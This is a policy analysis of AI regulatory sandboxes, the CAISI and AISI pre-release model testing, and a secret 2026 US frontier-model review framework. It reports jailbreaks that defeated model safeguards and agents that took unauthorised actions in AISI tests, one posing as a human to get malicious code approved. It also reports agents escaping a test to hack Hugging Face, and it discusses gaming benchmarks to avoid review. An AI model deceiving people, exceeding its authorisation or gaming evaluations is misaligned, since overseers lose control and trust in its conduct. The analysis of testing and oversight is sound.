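The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made further concessions two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It had found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's contract preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms could have made that right nearly worthless. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding checks for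 blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Flecainide has since come off the list.

Critics also wanted Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, but could still serve those who declined. A strict requirement would shut out many patients, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. However, the same memo calls for laboratory results for patients taking blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone, so the list still included some drugs that need such monitoring.

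### What changed in the next agreements

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more medical pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will draft physiotherapy plans, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments, including to patients who have never had them.

The terms for new treatments are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. Two independent doctors must approve each AI-generated prescription in the first stage. To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and stop every time a rule requires it to. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors. Utah is also bringing in outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health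 care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

So far, the clearest public benefit of the Doctronic pilot is that the state has learned to write better contracts. Agreement rates don't measure whether patients take their medicine more regularly or stay healthier, and those expected benefits were a large part of the case for the pilot.

Texas created a comparable sandbox under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. Participants can test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain state licences, and state agencies may not punish them for breaking the waived rules. They report quarterly, compared with monthly in Utah. The Texas law expressly requires the state to keep participants' trade secrets confidential, a firmer promise than Utah gave Doctronic for its monthly reports.

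### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Cruz's bill has no cosponsors and has seen no action since its introduction on September 10, 2025, according to AIP's page *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Cruz chairs the committee responsible for the bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November 2026. A reintroduced bill would therefore go to a committee under Democratic control.

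Under the *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, a company with a US business, or plans to establish one, would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP would have 14 days to forward the application to the agency that enforces the rule in question. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who would have 60 days to rule and could overturn the refusal.

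The director could also request a waiver without waiting for a company to ask. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that if the agency refused, the director could appeal and then decide that appeal. Companies could then apply to use the waiver.

The bill covers almost every federal regulation and guidance document, including regulations that Congress ordered agencies to write. It does not allow waivers of federal statutes or state laws, and consumers keep their existing rights to sue for damages.

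| | Utah | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agency that enforces the rule block a waiver? | Yes | No, the White House can overrule it |
| Longest possible relief | 3 years | 10 years |
| Regular reports in the first two years | 24 | 3 |
| Deadline for reporting serious harm | 24 hours in the newest medical pilots | 72 hours |
| Report to lawmakers | Annual | Annual, naming each participant |

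The director could inspect a participant's records, and companies would have to warn consumers when a product was still being tested. OSTP's annual report to Congress would describe benefits and harms to the public and include all materials related to the programme. But the bill would not require companies to disclose trade secrets publicly, so the public might see much less than Congress.

### An experiment or a route to repeal

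Supporters present the bill as a way to find out which rules no longer make sense. The Cato Institute points to California's programme for testing driverless cars, which allowed monitored trials of a technology that was then prohibited. Regulators could similarly use a federal sandbox to gather evidence for lasting reform. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* describes the bill as taking Utah's approach to the federal level.

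The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published on September 22, 2026, argues that the bill uses innovation as a pretext for an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The National Taxpayers Union (2025), which favours sandboxes, also criticised the bill, telling the Senate committee that it treats the sandbox mainly as a source of jobs, concentrates power in OSTP and allows long waivers without a clear rationale.

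The bill's definitions support the critics. A company could seek a waiver for any business model or production method that uses AI even "in part". A chemical manufacturer that schedules production with AI could ask for relief from a pollution rule, although it would have to explain why it needed the waiver. The agency would weigh benefits, such as jobs or the company's own efficiency, against three kinds of harm, none of which covers wildlife: injury to people's health, physical damage to consumers' property, and unfair or deceptive trade practices.

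The bill also creates a fast way to repeal rules permanently. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could approve the changes by simple majorities after limited debate, without a Senate filibuster. The bill describes these as rules that companies have shown they can operate safely without. But OSTP's director would also have to list any rule that should be repealed "for any reason", and explain why even rules that agencies refused to waive should be changed or repealed. That last requirement may be a drafting error. The bill doesn't require a list of rules that the tests showed to be worth keeping.

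On this evidence, the Center for American Progress reads the text more accurately than the supporters do. Reason's comparison with Utah fails on the most important point, because Utah's regulators can refuse a waiver and federal agencies could not. Goodwin's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* overstates the criticism when it calls the exemptions nearly limitless, since statutes would still bind companies and Congress would have to vote for any permanent repeal.

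Even a successful trial would be weak evidence for repeal. Suppose ten companies operated for two years without a rule and reported no harm. Each would have done so under a written agreement to reduce the risks, knowing that the government could revoke its waiver. Repeal would free every company from the rule without imposing any of those conditions.

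## Pre-release testing by the American and British AI institutes

Developers of frontier models take part in pre-release testing by CAISI and Britain's AISI under voluntary agreements. Companies in Utah's sandbox give the state data in return for relief from a rule, but these developers get no such relief, because neither country requires them to submit a model for government testing before release. Neither the developers nor the two governments have published the testing terms in full.

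In 2024 both bodies were called the AI Safety Institute. The American one was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order had directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Most of the centre's known work with developers took place under the name CAISI.

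### What is public about the agreements

The American institute's first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety. The companies later renegotiated these agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026.

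NIST's announcement that day gives the fullest public account of the terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them, test them again afterwards and carry out related research.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Experts from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security.
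- The government and the developer share information, and the developer may use it to improve the product.

Classified testing is useful because a good test question about nuclear weapons may itself contain secrets, so an official couldn't type it into a company's ordinary systems.

The announcement does not mention how many days CAISI gets, whether a developer can redact or veto a report, or how long the government keeps what it learns. It also does not cover intellectual property, such as who owns the test transcripts or whether a company may train its next model on the government's questions. The five companies may well have promises of confidentiality in writing, but outsiders cannot check whether these bind the other agencies in the taskforce.

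The Commerce Department removed the details of the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The department did not immediately explain the removal.

CAISI has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware notes, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Independent en Español's Spanish version of an Associated Press report from November 2026. The government pushed out one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has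 been filling in.

### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes have published two full reports on American models that they tested together before release. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released that December. Each institute ran its own tests, compared methods with the other and gave the developer its initial findings before launch.

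The institutes tested Claude's biological, hacking and software skills and the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 for the same skills but did not test its safeguards. The table gives some of the main results, along with the best score among the older models that the same institute tested for comparison.

| Model | Tester | Task | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
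| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Improving other AI models | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | US | The same 40 hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | Hacking, "apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | UK | Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |

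Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%), and the comparison model solved 14 (35%). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

The score also depends on how many attempts a model gets. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which gave a score of 45%. On a single attempt, o1 succeeded 35% of the time on average. With a 35% chance on every challenge, it would have solved nearly all of them within ten attempts, since 1 − 0.65^10 is about 99%. It must therefore have usually solved some challenges and almost never solved many others. The ten-attempt score is more useful to a security agency than the single-attempt average, because an attacker can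 try again.

In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most of the American institute's multiple-choice questions. When the testers gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about such sequences. The British institute also tested Claude's biological skills but chose not to publish the findings.

The American institute found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The British institute found that its own jailbreaks and public ones routinely did the same. Anthropic released the model anyway, which shows how little a bad result obliged a developer to do. The release was not necessarily reckless, since other companies' models had the same weakness, a developer can have safeguards outside the model, and Claude's dangerous skills were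 still modest.

Both reports state that their results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The testers had a "limited period" of access, and neither report gives the number of days. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) expected users to find better ways than the testers had to get results from the model and to get around its safeguards. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a person would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could do.

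The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so staff had to build workarounds and run the full set of tests twice. It also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of the hacking tests and judged how realistic the tasks were. Automatic scoring could not show whether a model that solved a competition puzzle would also be useful in a real attack.

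### Flaws that developers fixed

The best evidence that government testing improves products comes from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. In some circumstances an attacker could have combined the two to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but did this part of the testing on the released version, so users were exposed for a time.

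AISI's work for OpenAI started earlier in the process. In May 2025, before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 were released, it began testing their safeguards against biological misuse, and it sent in more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic described similar help the same month. Both institutes had tested early versions of its filters for blocking dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found, and it redesigned the filters' structure after one attack revealed a problem that a patch would not have fixed.

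These cases are believable because the companies admitted flaws in their own products. They are also a selected sample, since developers have little reason to describe flaws they failed to fix.

AISI has some evidence that safeguards have improved across companies. Its testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025. That is roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI's feedback probably contributed, but companies also use their own testers and pay outsiders to find flaws, so AISI can't take credit for all of the improvement. It could still break the safeguards of every system it tested.

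AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, and the model solved the institute's most advanced hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help and extra vetting for users who want broader access. This could be a success for pre-release testing, but OpenAI may have planned those safeguards before AISI reported its result.

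### Why outsiders can't judge CAISI's 40 evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave that total without listing the models, tests or results, or defining what counts as an evaluation. The total could include anything from a month's work on a new model to an afternoon's check of an update.

The total number of evaluations doesn't measure the quality of the testing. If CAISI found no serious flaws in 40 evaluations, the models might have been safe or the tests too easy, and if it found many, the developers might have fixed all of them or none. To judge the testing, an outsider would need to know at least which models CAISI tested, how long it had, what it looked for and what the developer changed afterwards. Outsiders also can't repeat tests on models that were never released or on versions without safeguards.

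The secrecy also weakens the pressure on developers, as Dye's version of the unraveling argument predicts. When a developer announces a new model without mentioning CAISI, customers can't tell whether CAISI found a problem, found nothing or never saw the model.

CAISI has been even less open since June 2026. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's June 2 executive order, which set up a separate review of frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's article, reports that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that they acted because of growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks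 or develop biological weapons. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The concern about misuse is reasonable, since attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. But it is a better reason to withhold particular findings than to stop the reports. The British institute had already shown in 2024 that a tester can leave out its biological results and publish the rest.

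In a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement or a promise of confidentiality. Reports of that kind don't show how CAISI handles a bad result from an American company.

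The pause has lasted for months. Congress began asking about it in August, according to Independent en Español, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre still publishes guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person with a task (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Outsiders can therefore see some of its thinking about methods, but not its test results for particular American models.

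The centre's independence is also in question. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The public cannot tell which side is right while the results stay secret.

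### What AISI publishes

AISI has been much more willing to publish. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that AISI published its own test results within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Two days after AISI published, the government wrote to British business leaders about the danger and how to respond.

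The results for GPT-6.2 Astra served the same purpose. They came out about two weeks after the model's release, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge organisations to reassess their defences and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. The centre also noted that the tested version lacked the public version's barriers against hacking. A secret report to ministers could not have warned all the companies that might be attacked.

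In August 2026 AISI published test results that embarrassed two developers and raised questions about its own methods. AISI ran 122 hacking tests on seven models. In ten of the tests, models took 19 actions the researchers had not authorised, according to Digi24's *Un raport britanic confirmă*, a Romanian news report. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get a person to approve malicious code it had written, The Indian Express reported. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

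Both companies replied that AISI had tested the models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic called the conditions unrepresentative but opened its own investigation, and OpenAI said they did not reflect ordinary use. The objection is fair against claims about how often customers will see such behaviour. It is weaker as a defence of the models, because AISI removed protections to find out what the models could do and had not asked them to deceive anybody. The agents had also directed some of their activity at real people and organisations, so a government test without safeguards can itself put the public at risk.

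### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A voluntary promise can be so vague that people cannot agree whether a company has kept it. Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, until April 16. The first version of the card was short and included little about outside testing.

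In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its commitments. They objected to the delay and to the lack of information about whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part in the testing. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that AISI and other outside testers checked the safety of its models, including Gemini 2.5. It had earlier explained the missing model card by describing the March release as experimental.

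Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a release. Google called the model experimental, but the public could use it, and misuse it, as easily as a finished product. The lawmakers had a strong argument on this point, since a safety document that appears 22 days late can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

Their case on government testing was weaker. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how governments are involved in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company can comply without giving AISI a model before release. Google's statement that AISI had checked Gemini 2.5 doesn't establish whether the check took place before March 25. A better promise would have specified the tester and a minimum number of days for testing, and defined release as the first time anyone outside the company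 and its testers can use the model.

### The dispute over British access

AISI depends on foreign companies for nearly everything it tests, because Britain has no major frontier developer. In September 2025 the American and British governments promised to advance their institutes' partnership and exchange staff, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A year later the White House was asking American companies to delay AISI's access to their models.

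Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of partners on September 1, 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models.

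On September 24 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

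The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not comment on the request. Its launch announcement had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others, including some abroad, as quickly as possible. This suggests that Anthropic was following the government's wishes, though it is unclear whether the White House had made its request by September 1.

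British officials played down the problem. The government said it still worked closely with the United States and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders", according to Business Standard. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, citing GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested in late August before OpenAI released it. He wrote that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported. If rival models have similar abilities, testing one reveals much about the danger they pose, but not the flaws in another company's safeguards.

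OpenAI's decision to share GPT-6 Astra is consistent with a policy covering every new model if American testers had already finished testing it, because the White House asked for them to go first, not for a permanent ban on sharing.

The American government has a good reason to test first. If a new model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, the government will want to repair them before more people have a version without safeguards. But AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and if it has to wait for the Americans on a similar schedule, it may get no time before the launch. It could still test the public version, but the developer would have lost the chance to fix a flaw before customers used the model. This would also hurt the United States, because AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and its warnings are public. In 2024 the two institutes avoided the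 problem by testing at the same time.

AISI's access has since improved. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name the others. AISI then tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Neither announcement shows that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

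### When a test finds a dangerous model

AISI has no power to delay a release or order a change. Farrell thinks the EU could fill this gap with its own enforcement powers. If either institute found a model too dangerous to release, the developer would decide what to do.

In October 2026 British MPs asked two developers what they would do if AISI or the intelligence services warned them about a model. OpenAI's representative said the company would investigate at once and could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release the model. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they don't always control a model once another company is hosting it, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report. This limited control is a strong reason to test before release, while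 the developer can still stop the model without another company's help. Under these promises, the company itself judges whether the evidence is convincing, when a rival may be about to launch.

In a letter of September 4 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She also asked whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

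On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He cited a letter in which AISI said it had found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He wants an international agreement in 2027 under which independent experts could check how developers manage the risks. In the meantime his government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but developers can decline that help.

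## The confidential US review framework of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers of the most capable AI models to let federal agencies examine the models before release. The order overlaps with CAISI's voluntary testing agreements but gives security agencies the leading role. The government has refused to publish the framework it wrote under the order, so outsiders know about it mostly from the order, leaks and a lawsuit.

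### From first contact to trusted partners

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework. Together they create a review with five steps:

1. The developer contacts the government while the model is still in development and asks whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
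2. The government assesses the model using the benchmark, which is the joint responsibility of the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The aim is to let organisations such as banks and power companies find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool.

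The order describes the third step less clearly than most accounts do. It directs agencies to assess models and set the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Grammatically, that phrase could refer to the threshold alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as covering both the threshold and the decision on each model. The Office of Senator Budd interprets it as including the decision about when to share assessments with developers. The order requires sharing only "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

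Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as the last 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's access could begin on September 1, two months before the public launch.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold as the order describes it.

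The order requires access to come with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk, the misuse of access by someone authorised to have it. It also requires limits on use and disclosure. A limit on use could prevent the problem in *Monsanto*, where an agency used one company's data to judge a competitor's product. But the order doesn't define "appropriate", and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wants legally enforceable protections needs a separate contract.

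The order also bars any reading of its section on frontier models that would "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for staying out of the scheme and does not address what should happen if the agencies think a model is too dangerous to release.

### How 90 days became 30

A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days looks like a compromise between the two. Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump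 Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the delay to worries about overregulation.

The companies had a strong commercial reason to object. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a model that waited 90 days might be out of date when it reached customers. The shorter period still contains about 21 working days, just enough for the longest category of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, but it is a maximum, and a developer could offer less.

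The voluntary approach predated the 30-day limit. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". Tech Policy Press reports that by May the draft already contained the ban on licensing. Besides the number of days, the main late change BGR identifies is that the agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary.

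### Rules that companies could read but not copy

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. According to Bot Mutiny's description of the government's index of withheld records, the document is seven pages long and dated July 31. On August 4 officials presented it to invited companies. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms among those present.

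Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies had commented on an earlier draft of the framework, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final text. Companies have since had to rely largely on memory. This is unlikely to reassure developers about their trade secrets, because the protections they were promised may be in a document they don't have. Individual companies may have signed separate agreements.

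People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters that day. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the government take part.

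Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This would avoid the trouble testers had with an early version of o1, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

One reported rule limits employees' access to the model during the 30 days. Fortune points out that this might mean the developer's own staff. If so, the company could hardly keep improving the model while the government tested it. The rule is an ordinary precaution against leaks if it covers government employees instead. The order's reference to insider risk fits either reading.

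The final text had no process for companies to publicly report incidents in which an unreleased model causes harm, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during internal testing weeks earlier. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. In September, a White House official told Axios that work with the industry on implementing the framework was continuing.

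The framework has not come out through the courts either. In October the government refused to release any of the 30 records, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects properly classified information. Yet in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, adding that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The two positions can be consistent, because the government can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, but a judge may want to know what changed. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the refusal as of November 6.

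Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The best-known case is public because OpenAI chose to talk about it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His comment is weak evidence about the quality of the review because OpenAI benefits from good relations with its reviewers.

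### Government influence over who gets new models

The government was deciding who could use some frontier models before it had finished the framework. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the controls covered foreign citizens, companies and governments, as well as every location outside the United States. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans. It had 90 minutes to comply, Protect Democracy alleges, and the government at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for trusted partners it chose.

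The department lifted the controls on June 30 but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

OpenAI had a milder experience with GPT-5.6. Altman announced that the company was launching it as a limited preview "at the request of the US government" instead of releasing it widely as planned. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

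In July the White House also launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the order had called for to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. CNBC soon reported that GOLD EAGLE would also approve which organisations could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

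The 28 withheld messages about trusted partners support part of CNBC's account. They date from June 25 to September 17, and the first came five weeks before the date on the framework. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists it received for national-security purposes. This suggests that companies supplied the candidates and officials approved them, but the index doesn't show how many the officials rejected, or why.

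Even a fair selection gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage. A bank on the list can repair its systems weeks before a bank that isn't, and a software company can start building products on the new model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in June that the power to make this selection could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

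### The case for secret thresholds

The framework involves two kinds of secrecy, for different reasons. One protects what the government learns about a company's model, which may include trade secrets or instructions useful to attackers. The other hides the government's own rules. A company can reasonably insist on the first without needing the second, just as tax returns can be confidential although the tax code is public.

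The rules also have several parts, some of which are much more sensitive than others.

| Part of the rules | Best reason to hide it | Who needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Developers could train for them, and attackers could learn from them | Experts who check that the tests work |
| Threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Developers with models near the line |
| Procedure and data protection | It might reveal a few details of government security | Any company deciding whether to take part |
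| Criteria for trusted partners | Applicants might tailor their answers | Organisations that want early access |

The argument for hiding the benchmark is good. Suppose it has 100 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it solves 60. A developer whose model solves 63 could train it to fail four of them, bringing the score down to 59 without making the model much less dangerous. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the start-up founder Siméon Campos said that companies might try to game benchmarks to avoid regulation. Publishing a realistic test might also expose weaknesses in American systems.

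Hiding the threshold does less to prevent gaming than hiding the tasks. A developer that knew the threshold but not the tasks could still weaken its model's hacking skills in general, but it would have to guess by how much, and customers who use the model to find security flaws would notice. In a voluntary scheme, a developer can avoid review more easily by not submitting the model. Gaming is a serious danger mainly if companies feel they must take part, or want the credit for taking part without the delay.

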